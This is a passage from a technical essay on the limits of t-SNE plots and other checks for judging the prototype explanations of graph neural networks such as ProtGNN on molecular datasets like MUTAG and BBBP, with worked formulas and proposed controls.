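Finally, the exercise needs several training runs. A random sample of inputs from one trained network supports conclusions about that network only, and the three sets of ProtGNN drawings show how much can change between runs. Five runs with different seeds and data splits would give 50 prototypes on MUTAG. The share of runs in which a nitro group appears among the mutagenic prototypes would then measure how often ProtGNN finds it, which is more informative than the current argument over whether it does.

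## How t-SNE draws a plot and what can be inferred from one

A t-SNE plot avoids the selection problem of case studies because it can show every graph in a dataset, each as a dot on a plane. Zhang and colleagues add one such plot to their four ProtGNN examples. How much a reader can infer from its clusters depends on how t-SNE places the dots. Researchers have proved both that t-SNE keeps real clusters apart and that it can produce a clearly clustered plot from data with hardly any clustering.

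t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, is a method for drawing points that have too many coordinates to plot directly, such as a graph embedding of 128 numbers. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published it in 2008.

### From distances to dots

The algorithm first turns distances into affinities. For each point i, every other point j gets a number that falls off with distance along a bell curve:

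$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

A point's affinities to the other points sum to 1, and the width σ_i sets how quickly they fall with distance. For a point with three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, the affinities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 when σ_i = 1, and 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 when σ_i = 2.

Users set the widths indirectly, through a parameter called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point:

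$$\mathrm{Perp}_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j\neq i} p_{j|i}\ln p_{j|i}\Big).$$

In the example, the perplexity is 1.7 for the narrow curve and 2.8 for the wide one. The program adjusts each σ_i until every point has the same perplexity, which is 30 by default in the official software. Points in crowded regions therefore get narrow curves and isolated points get wide ones, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally dense on the plot. The program then averages p_{j|i} and p_{i|j} and divides by the number of points, n, to get p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n, so that the affinities of all pairs sum to 1.

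The dots on the plane have affinities too, with a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}} .$$

t-SNE computes the affinity between two dots on the plane with the Student t-distribution, which gives the method its "t" and has a much heavier tail than a bell curve. An older version of the method used exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the dots. With that formula, affinity falls to a thousandth of its maximum when the dots are 2.6 units apart, compared with 31.6 units for the t-distribution. Clusters in the older plots crowded together, according to *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (Calder, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the heavier tail relieves this. The wide white gaps on a t-SNE plot are therefore partly a result of using the t-distribution.

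The last step is to move the dots until the q values match the p values as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

Each term is weighted by p_ij, so errors are penalised mainly for pairs that were close in the original data. If a pair has p = 0.01 and the plot gives it q = 0.001, the term is 0.023. If a pair has p = 0.001 and the plot gives it q = 0.01, the term is −0.0023, and the error is penalised only because the q values must sum to 1, which leaves less for the other pairs. Calder and colleagues call this asymmetry deliberate. No flat plot can preserve all distances, so t-SNE favours short distances and allows long ones to be distorted.

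Gradient descent does the moving. The dots start at random positions near the centre, and at each step dot i moves against the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_{ij}-q_{ij}}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}\,(y_i-y_j),$$

which pulls a pair together when p_ij is larger than q_ij and pushes it apart when p_ij is smaller. For the first part of the run the program multiplies every p_ij by a constant, a trick called early exaggeration. The constant was 4 for 50 steps in the 2008 paper and 12 for 250 steps in van der Maaten's 2014 version. The extra attraction forms tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can still move past each other. The procedure ends in an arrangement that small moves can't improve. Many such arrangements usually exist, and a different random start may lead to a different one.

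### When separate clusters stay separate

The main theorems in favour of t-SNE are about early exaggeration. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, assume that any two points of the same cluster have an affinity of at least 1/(10·n·m), where n is the number of points and m is the size of the cluster. They also assume that the dots start very close together and that the exaggeration constant α and the step size h suit the data. The diameter of each cluster on the plot then shrinks exponentially until it is at most

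$$c\,h\Big(\alpha\sum_{j\ \text{in other clusters}}p_{ij}+\frac{1}{n}\Big),$$

where c is a fixed constant. The less affinity a cluster has with the others, the smaller it gets. With the standard values, α = 12 and h = 200, the condition on the parameters holds up to about 24,000 points.

Shrinking alone does not keep clusters apart, since two of them could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger call this extremely unlikely when the dots start at random positions, but do not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, also tracked the centres of the clusters and proved that the clusters separate under two conditions. First, the clusters must be roughly spherical, meaning that each point in cluster ℓ has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance b_ℓ, and any two points in the cluster have a squared distance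 of at least b_ℓ/(1+γ). Second, points from different clusters must have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two b values. Then, with high probability, each dot ends up at least twice as far from any dot of another cluster as from any dot of its own.

Real data rarely meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, tested them on several datasets with known clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum affinity was not met by 23% of within-cluster pairs in a standard benchmark of object photographs and 48% in one of handwritten digits. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on every dataset at every value of γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE can still reveal clusters when they fail. For example, it groups Linderman and Steinerberger's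 own digit images well, even though those images violate their assumption.

Both theorems show that clustered data produce a clustered plot, but a reader has to reason from the plot back to the data. Linderman and Steinerberger offer one inference in that direction. If clustered data produce k clusters on a plot drawn with strong exaggeration, the data contain exactly k clusters. But this assumes that the data are clustered, which is often what the plot is meant to establish.

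### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how badly the reverse inference can go. They measure the strength of a clustering mainly by the silhouette score. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other points of its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The score is

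$$S(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}},$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. It approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, is 0 when they are no further apart than their own members are, and is negative when points lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

By their main theorem, if a dataset has a positive silhouette score, then for every smaller positive score there is an "impostor" dataset with that score that produces exactly the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity. These plots include every arrangement where gradient descent can stop. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. The same holds for two other common measures of cluster strength.

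The proof needs only one line of algebra. Add a constant C to every squared distance, and the affinities become

$$\frac{e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

The factor with C cancels, so the affinities are the same. Their perplexity is then the same too, and the search finds the same σ_i. The rest of the algorithm uses only the affinities, so it processes both datasets identically.

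We can build points with the enlarged distances by giving each original point its own new axis and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) on two new axes, which adds exactly C to their squared distance.

Suppose two equal clusters have a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 4 between points in different clusters. The distances are 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20. Each point is then only 1.5% further from the other cluster than from its own, and its silhouette score falls to about 0.015. The t-SNE plot is identical, because with 2σ² = 1, a member of the same cluster has e³ ≈ 20 times the affinity of a member of the other cluster both before and after the change.

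Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets are hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor data are far weaker.

An exact impostor with n points needs n − 1 dimensions, because the construction moves every point in its own direction. Embeddings of 128 numbers, like ProtGNN's, can therefore contain an exact impostor of at most 129 graphs. But ordinary high-dimensional noise has a similar effect, since it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Arora and colleagues' positive theorem covers such data. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, it requires the centres to be about d^{1/4} apart, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, while each cloud has a radius of about d^{1/2}. For example, in 10,000 dimensions with a factor of 3, the centres are 30 apart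 and the radius is 100. The silhouette score of these data is only about 0.02, yet t-SNE separates the clouds cleanly.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the plot is used for. The two clouds are real, and finding them under so much noise helps someone exploring unfamiliar data. Bergam and colleagues say that insensitivity to an added constant may help filter noise. But a reader who infers strong separation from a clean gap will be badly wrong about these data.

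### Small changes and single points

Adding a constant to all the distances in a dataset doesn't change its t-SNE plot, and neither does rescaling them. If the constant is large, the distances become nearly equal. Any dataset therefore has an "impostor", a dataset with the same plot whose points are all almost exactly one unit apart. Two datasets with completely different plots have impostors with almost identical distances, yet the impostors' plots are just as different. Bergam and colleagues drew several plots with very different shapes by changing the distances in a set of 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1%. They chose these changes deliberately, so the examples don't show how often random noise would have the same effect. However, many high-dimensional datasets do have nearly equal distances.

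Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that when data points are all exactly the same distance apart, the best possible plot by t-SNE's own measure puts all the dots in the same place. They also find that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best plot puts almost all the dots in one tiny region, under the simplifying assumption that every point has the same fixed σ.

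Adding one point can also hide clusters that are clearly visible without it. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the plot. With this many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the mean is only about half its squared distance to another point, so the mean becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data. Much of the affinity that had been between points in the same cluster shifts to the mean. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. The extra point hardly changed the plot from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that plots the directions in which the data vary most.

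Bergam and colleagues constructed two datasets, with silhouette scores of 0 and 0.42, that have identical t-SNE plots at a perplexity of 1 once the mean of each dataset is added to it as a point. On real data they needed to add more points. They represented 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics by vectors from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and added 220 points placed to link the groups. This halved the silhouette score of the plot.

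t-SNE also tends to hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the rest of the data by the diameter of the rest. For large datasets, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on any finished t-SNE plot, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. This happens because the algorithm makes each point's affinities sum to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is very far away, so these affinities always pull an outlier towards the other points. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE could likewise place a molecule unlike anything in the training data inside a cluster.

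### Broken lines and missing clusters

A t-SNE plot can show groups that the data do not contain. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, repeated an experiment by Linderman and Steinerberger with 2,000 points spread evenly along a straight line. From a random start at perplexity 5, t-SNE broke the line into many separate pieces. In another test, they ran t-SNE on a square grid of 400 points at perplexity 4, and two of nine random starts split the grid into two well-separated parts.

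Judging by the numbers for the line, poor optimization is probably not the cause. The table gives the quantity that t-SNE minimizes, leaving out a term that is the same for every plot, so lower is better.

| Plot of the line | Value |
|---|---|
| Random start | −5.482 |
| Start from a PCA plot | −5.476 |
| The straight line itself, drawn flat | −1.123 |

The plot from the random start scores best, although the PCA start preserved more of the line's shape. A faithful drawing scores far worse than either, though part of that gap may come from its small scale, since spread-out plots tend to score better. Calder and colleagues provide some theory for the breaks. They derive a formula for what t-SNE minimizes as the number of points grows, and prove that when one-dimensional data is plotted in one dimension, arrangements with breaks can be exactly as good as the best smooth one. In two dimensions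 the question is still partly open. Haridas and Murray argue that for data with rotational symmetry the forces balance at infinitely many arrangements, but their proof relies on two conjectures.

Yang and colleagues document the opposite error, in which t-SNE fails to show clusters that exist. They chose five datasets whose affinity matrices have a clear block pattern, with most of the high affinities inside clusters. Even with ten times the usual number of steps, three of the plots looked like a single diamond full of tiny groups, one like a ball and one like a hairball. For the three smallest datasets, they also tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other optimizers. The other optimizers usually reached a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence without showing the clusters any better, while a different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly at a higher divergence.

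These datasets range from 58,000 to 11 million points, all too large for the standard settings to satisfy Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. t-SNE may fail in this way less often on a few hundred molecules. But the comparison with the other method suggests that the objective also contributes to the failures, and a better optimizer would not fix that. A plot without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data has none.

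### What a plot may still tell about neighbours

A defender of t-SNE can reply that it was never meant to show distances. In Bergam and colleagues' impostors, adding a constant changes every distance but keeps their order, so each point has the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on. In the example with squared distances of 101 and 104, every point is still closer to all members of its own cluster than to any member of the other. If someone claims only that molecules of the same class are each other's nearest neighbours, the claim holds as well for the impostor as for the original.

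This is a good reply for claims about order, but not for claims about a model that computes with distances, as ProtGNN does. Suppose one of the points in the example is a prototype. Under ProtGNN's similarity formula, a point in the same cluster scores 0.69 against it and a point in the other cluster scores 0.22. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these scores to 0.0099 and 0.0096. The plot stays the same, but the prototype's similarity scores for the two clusters are now nearly equal.

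The reply also depends on the plot keeping neighbours together, which it does only in part. In the experiment with two Gaussian clouds, the mean was the nearest neighbour of most of the 400 points, but a dot on a plane can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves more generally that, for almost all inputs, any method that draws data in a fixed small number of dimensions misrepresents some of the neighbourhoods.

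Li and Mossel took random points on a high-dimensional sphere and removed a band around the equator, leaving two caps. Their numerical examples are mostly consistent with t-SNE separating the two caps but, within each cap, placing most points next to others that were not originally close to them. If so, cluster membership can be reliable even when neighbours within the cluster are not, and a dot's position within its class may not be meaningful.

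Measurements on real data also show that t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods imperfectly. *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE* (2026) notes that t-SNE often preserves neighbourhoods better than other methods, but its scores are often low in absolute terms and its errors are uneven across the plot. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compares t-SNE with UMAP, a popular alternative, on trustworthiness, which drops when a plot creates false neighbours, and continuity, which drops when it separates true ones. t-SNE did better on both in many settings, but on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, small disturbances of the data lowered its scores more sharply than UMAP's. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP, like t-SNE, varies wildly on nearly equidistant points and hides outliers.

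Measurements in the original embedding space are better evidence about neighbours than any t-SNE plot, because they avoid the distortions t-SNE introduces. If the embeddings are available, a few lines of code can compute the share of each graph's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same class, and a few more can compute the silhouette score.

### How scientists read such plots

Visualization researchers have known about many of these limits for years, but not everyone who uses the plots does. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers (20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics). Most of the plots in those papers come from PCA, so the review is better evidence of how people read dimensionality reduction plots in general than of how they read t-SNE plots.

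Of the 71 papers, 46 compare clusters on the plot and 34 give meaning to whole regions or axes. Cashman and colleagues found that papers commonly interpret the distance between clusters even when the method does not preserve large distances. Some papers label the axes "TSNE1" and "TSNE2" or treat the plot's four quadrants as meaningful, although directions on a t-SNE plot have no fixed meaning. Others draw ellipses around groups of dots, as if borders on the plot were borders in the data. A few run statistical tests on the reduced coordinates as if these were the original measurements, even though the reduction distorts the data.

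Papers usually name the software but often leave out settings such as the perplexity. Cashman and colleagues think most of these papers used the defaults, but a reader can't rule out that someone tried several settings and kept the plot that best fitted the hypothesis. This would be a selection problem similar to the one in case studies.

Researchers most often used the plots to confirm something they already believed. They colour the dots by a known category, see that the colours separate, and conclude that the measurements contain enough information to tell the categories apart. One of the physics papers, for example, used separate clusters on a PCA plot as confirmation that an electronic "tongue" can recognise which flower a honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full data for this purpose instead, because a classifier can use the information that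 the plot discards.

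## Prototypes plotted among graph embeddings

The t-SNE plot in the ProtGNN paper covers one dataset, BBBP. Dots are molecule embeddings, stars are prototypes, and colours mark the classes. Zhang and colleagues observe that the prototypes "can occupy the centers of graph embeddings" and say this "verifies the effectiveness of prototype learning". They do not give the perplexity or say whether the dots are training molecules, test molecules or both.

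The plot is reasonable evidence that training moved the prototypes to where the losses push them, but it gives almost no support to the larger claim that the prototypes capture meaningful structure.

### What the training losses already ensure

Take the k training graphs whose nearest own-class prototype is p, with embeddings f₁ to f_k, and call their average μ. The cluster loss penalises their squared distances from p, and the average of these is a sum of two parts:

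$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\lVert f_i-p\rVert^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\lVert f_i-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert \mu-p\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on p, so this part of the loss is lowest when p = μ, at the centre of the prototype's graphs. The clustering algorithm k-means minimises the same quantity. Running k-means with five centres per class on the embeddings of a GNN without prototypes would also give a plot with stars in the middle of the dots.

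The separation loss complicates this a little by pushing prototypes and graphs of different classes apart. Suppose a prototype of class A is the nearest own-class prototype for some graphs whose embeddings have mean μ_A, and the nearest wrong prototype for equally many graphs of class B, whose embeddings have mean μ_B. With ProtGNN's weights of 0.10 and 0.05, and with the graph embeddings held fixed, the two losses balance at p = 2μ_A − μ_B, which lies beyond μ_A on the side away from μ_B. In training the graph embeddings move too, and the cluster loss pulls those of class A toward the prototype. The losses therefore favour stars that lie near dots of their own colour and far from the others, but they don't guarantee a star at the exact centre.

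Training can fail to place a prototype among the graph embeddings of its own class. The cluster loss counts only the prototype nearest to each graph, so it doesn't move a prototype that is nearest to none. The classification loss hardly moves a distant prototype either, because the similarity score changes about a thousand times more slowly at a squared distance of 10 than at 0.1. A prototype that starts far from the embeddings can therefore stay there. If every star on the BBBP plot lies among dots of its own colour, the plot usefully shows that this didn't happen in that run.

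A plot from a run without the cluster and separation losses would have been more informative, because the training objective would not then by itself put the stars in the center. Zhang and colleagues varied the weights of both losses on BBBP, but they report only the effect on performance.

### The star and the drawing

The plot also can't show whether the subgraph drawn for a prototype is meaningful. Each dot represents a whole molecule, with its atoms pooled into one vector, and neither axis corresponds to an atom, a bond or a word. If a ring and a nitro group had nearly the same embedding, the prototype's star would be in the same place whichever one the search selected.

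A central position may even be a sign that the drawn fragment no longer represents the prototype well. Right after projection, a prototype equals the embedding of a fragment, which can have as few as five atoms, while BBBP molecules have about 24 on average. If the network sums atom vectors to pool them, a fragment's embedding will usually be much smaller than a whole molecule's, so the prototype's star may start well outside the cloud of dots. Ordinary training then moves the prototype towards the middle and away from the embedding of its drawn fragment. Max pooling should weaken this effect. Zhang and colleagues don't say how long after a projection they made the plot, but adding a third symbol for the embeddings of the drawn fragments would show how far each prototype had moved.

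### Why classifiers separate the colours anyway

A classifier's embeddings tend to group by class even without prototypes or a cluster loss. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes an extreme form of this, called neural collapse. When training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the embeddings of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread as far apart as possible, and the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

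The last layer of a classifier receives only the embedding, so the loss is low for any arrangement that separates the classes widely, whatever features of the input the earlier layers used. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this with a simplified model that leaves out the input and lets training move each embedding freely. It proves that, for a standard classification loss with a penalty on large values, only collapsed arrangements reach the lowest loss.

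They then tested the idea on real networks by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a random one. Networks that were wide enough memorised the random labels without error, and their embeddings collapsed into tight, well-separated classes, even though the images in each class had nothing in common except their label.

The evidence on graphs is weaker. In *A Neural Collapse Perspective on Feature Evolution in Graph Neural Networks*, Kothapalli, Tirer and Bruna (2023) trained GNNs to sort the nodes of 1,000 synthetic graphs into two communities. The variation within each class fell during training but levelled off at a higher value than in image classifiers. They proved, again for a simplified model and a single graph, that exact collapse requires all nodes of a class to have the same proportions of neighbours from each class, a condition that random graphs rarely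 meet. This obstacle arises because the nodes are connected to each other. Since separate molecules are not connected, classifying whole molecules is closer to classifying photographs in this respect.

ProtGNN is probably far from full collapse on molecules, because it doesn't fit its training data perfectly. In Liu and colleagues' runs, its training accuracy averaged 79.5% on MUTAG and 85.8% on the larger Mutagenicity dataset. But a network with a simple final layer can't reach such accuracies unless its embeddings separate the classes fairly well. Some separation of colours on the plot therefore follows from the accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues had already reported in a table.

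If the embeddings collapsed fully, five prototypes could not stand for five different patterns, although the plot would look perfect. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns to sort ten kinds of photograph into animals and objects, with five kinds in each. If every photograph ends up at one of two points, a classifier that receives only these embeddings can identify the kind at most 20% of the time. Similarly, if all mutagenic molecules had the same embedding, those with a nitro group and those with only rings would get identical scores against every prototype.

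### Training on shuffled labels

Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests a control for the BBBP plot, which is to shuffle the labels among the training molecules, retrain ProtGNN and colour the dots by the shuffled labels. These labels are unrelated to chemistry, so if the stars again sat in the middle of separate colours, the original plot could not count as evidence that the network had found any chemistry.

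The result of training on shuffled labels is hard to predict. A GNN assigns the same embedding to any two molecules it can't tell apart, so it can't memorise different labels for them. A network that reaches only 80% to 86% on real labels may also do badly on shuffled ones, and the colours would then mix. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) reports that memorising wrong labels loosens the clusters, so the shuffled plot could be less tidy even if the network fits its labels. If the real labels produced much clearer clusters than the shuffled ones after equally long training, that would show that the embeddings reflect something real about the molecules, but not which part of the molecules matters.

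The control with shuffled labels needs a fixed number of training epochs. Its validation accuracy would stay near chance, so early stopping would end training at an arbitrary point.

### Choosing a kernel by eye

Liu and colleagues used t-SNE plots to choose the kernel for their model, GraphOracle. The model describes each graph by its similarity to every subgraph in a pool, and the kernel is the formula that computes these similarities from the embeddings. They plotted the MUTAG and BA-2Motifs datasets with three kernels. The classes looked most distinct with the radial basis function, which in their settings is exp(−d²/2) for two embeddings at distance d, so they adopted it for both accuracy and faithful explanations.

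Using a plot to make a design choice is less risky than using it as evidence for a finding, since later tests may still reveal a bad choice. But t-SNE adjusts to the density of the data, so the gaps on the three plots are not comparable. GraphOracle also has trainable layers after the kernel, which can separate classes that look mixed in a two-dimensional plot. Above all, class separation is a different property from faithfulness. For several other settings, such as the number of these layers, Liu and colleagues compared how much the predictions changed when they masked important subgraphs. They could have run the same test on the two rejected kernels, but they report no such scores for them.

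### A number in place of a plot

Dai and Wang used a measurement instead of a plot to compare the prototypes of their model, PxGNN, with those of other methods. They assigned every graph to its nearest prototype and computed the silhouette score of the resulting clusters. The embeddings came from a graph autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct graphs rather than classify them. For comparison, they also built prototypes by using three post-hoc methods (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX) to pick out the important part of a typical graph from each class.

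| Source of the prototypes | MUTAG | Graph-SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.579 | 0.259 |
| PGExplainer | 0.661 | 0.226 |
| SubgraphX | 0.660 | 0.249 |
| ProtGNN | 0.629 | 0.037 |
| PxGNN | 0.745 | 0.309 |

On Graph-SST2, ProtGNN's prototypes hardly divide the sentences into groups. A plot of ProtGNN's own embeddings could easily have hidden this, because ProtGNN's losses shape those embeddings around its prototypes. The losses don't affect the autoencoder's embeddings.

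ProtGNN also doesn't use these embeddings to classify graphs, so a low score doesn't show that its prototypes are badly placed for classification. The comparison may favour PxGNN because it learns to reconstruct graphs during training, as the autoencoder does, and takes its initial prototypes from graphs near k-means centres. The score also ignores class labels, so prototypes that only sorted molecules by size could score well. All five methods score above 0.57 on MUTAG, but Dai and Wang don't report how ten random molecules would score for comparison.

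When Dai and Wang raised the number of prototypes per class from two to six, the score first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to several similar prototypes covering the same pattern. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of prototypes for every method.

### Checks on the embeddings themselves

The claim that prototypes occupy the centres can be tested without a plot. For each prototype, one can take the graphs nearest to it within its class, find their mean, and divide the prototype's squared distance from that mean by the graphs' average squared distance from it. The ratio is 0 for a prototype at the mean and averages 1 for the graphs themselves, so a prototype with a ratio of 0.1 is far more central than a typical molecule, and one with a ratio of 1 is no more central than a molecule picked at random. Measuring from the mean of the whole class is also useful, but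 five distinct prototypes can't all lie at that mean.

Label purity, the share of a prototype's ten nearest graphs that belong to its class, is just as easy to compute and also needs a baseline. If three quarters of the molecules belonged to one class, a prototype of that class would have a purity of about 75% even if its neighbours were random.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, measure purity on the affinities that t-SNE computes before it places any dots. Their precision score is the share of a point's affinity that goes to points with the same label, and their recall score measures how well points with the same label connect to each other. For three well-separated clusters of 50 points, precision was perfect at a perplexity of 2, but recall was so low that the plot broke each cluster into fragments. Both scores were perfect at 68, and at 149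 precision fell to 0.37, close to the one third that chance would give. A single plot at one perplexity can therefore mislead in either direction, and these scores show in advance which settings are likely to do so.

All of these measurements should include molecules outside the network's training set. Hui and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, for several image classifiers on five datasets. The ratio often fell close to zero on the training images but never on the test images. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test classes became tighter and the training classes looser, so neat training clusters are a poor guide to new data. If the BBBP plot shows all 2,039 molecules, only about 204 of the dots come from the test set, and a reader would hardly notice if they were in the wrong places. A simple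 check is to compute the class means from training molecules and count the test molecules that lie nearest to the mean of the wrong class. This check follows from the nearest-mean rule in the review *Neural Collapse* (2022).

Another baseline is to replace the learned prototypes with the embeddings of randomly chosen training molecules from the same classes, and repeat the plot and the measurements. The stars for these random prototypes would mostly land among dots of their own colour, because the molecules belong to that class. The learned prototypes need to be clearly more central than the random ones. The k-means centres of an ordinary GNN show how central a prototype can be without prototype learning.

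Including the prototypes, drawn as stars, may also change the t-SNE plot. A central prototype lies near the mean of its graphs, so t-SNE may gather them around it, much as adding a single mean changed the plot in Bergam and colleagues' experiment. Running t-SNE with and without the prototypes would show whether the groups depend on them. The whole analysis is worth repeating over several training runs, t-SNE seeds and perplexities, with the spread of the measurements reported alongside their averages.

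### What the plot is good for

A t-SNE plot is a quick way to find problems with prototypes. Two prototypes plotted on top of each other may be duplicates, and the cosine between their vectors, which Zhang and colleagues computed on BBBP, shows whether they are. A prototype plotted far from every graph embedding is probably isolated in the original space too and contributes little to any prediction. However, a prototype plotted near graph embeddings may also be isolated, because t-SNE tends to hide outliers.

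A molecule whose dot lies deep among those of the other class may have a wrong label or a feature that misleads the network. Either way, it is a better candidate for a case study than another correct prediction.

Recolouring the plot can also suggest what the network responds to. Instead of colouring the dots by class, one could colour them by number of atoms, or by whether the molecule contains a particular chemical group. If the colours changed smoothly from small molecules on one side to large ones on the other, the network may well be responding to size. Comparing molecules of the same size from different classes would test this directly.

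## Tests against known structure

The makers of some datasets planted a pattern in each graph, or marked the atoms or words that they believe determine the label. Researchers can compare the highlighted part of each graph with the planted or marked part and report a score for the whole test set, which avoids both the selection problem of case studies and the distortions of t-SNE. But the score is misleading if the marked part doesn't determine the label. For molecules, the most common annotation treats a nitro group as the sign of a mutagen, and in MUTAG the presence of a nitro group probably doesn't distinguish the two classes.

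### Scoring an overlap

Suppose a molecule has 18 atoms, about the average in MUTAG, and the key consists of the three atoms of its nitro group. An explanation highlights five atoms: the nitrogen, one oxygen, the ring carbon next to the nitrogen, and that carbon's two neighbours in the ring. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, score such cases with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of atoms in both sets by the number in either:

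$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{2}{6}\approx 0.33 .$$

Five randomly chosen atoms would average 0.13, so 0.33 is well above chance. Five atoms can score at most 3/5 = 0.6, because the nitro group has only three atoms. ProtGNN's search stops at about five atoms, so the same limit would apply to its drawings.

A molecule may have several valid keys, for example two nitro groups. Agarwal and colleagues compute the index for each key and keep the highest value. This is fair, but it also raises the score of a random explanation, so the random baseline needs to be scored the same way.

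Many methods give every atom a score instead of selecting a few. The usual measure for these methods is the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which equals the probability that a random atom from the key scores higher than a random atom outside it. Random scores give 0.5 on average. In the example, suppose the nitrogen scores 0.9, the oxygens 0.8 and 0.3, the three ring carbons 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the other 12 atoms less than 0.3. The atom from the key scores higher in 42 of the 3 × 15 = 45 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.93. But the five highest-scoring atoms are the same five as before, so their Jaccard index is still 0.33. Results from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable.

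Neither measure works for a drawn prototype, which comes from a training molecule and shares no atoms with the molecule under test. Graph edit distance does, because it compares structure. It is the smallest number of changes (adding, deleting or relabelling a node or an edge) that turns one graph into another, so a lower count means a closer match. Turning the five-atom piece into a nitro group takes five changes if one ignores bond types: relabelling the carbon next to the nitrogen as an oxygen, then deleting the other two carbons and their two bonds.

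### The nitro group in MUTAG

The title of Debnath and colleagues' paper indicates that MUTAG consists of nitro compounds. If all 188 molecules are nitro compounds, the non-mutagenic ones have nitro groups too. According to its title, the paper relates mutagenicity to molecular orbital energies and hydrophobicity (how strongly a compound avoids water). Both depend on the whole molecule, not on whether it has a nitro group.

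A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of mutagenic molecules with a nitro group, b the share of non-mutagenic ones, and π the share of all molecules that are mutagenic. Then

$$P(\text{mutagenic}\mid \mathrm{NO_2})=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}.$$

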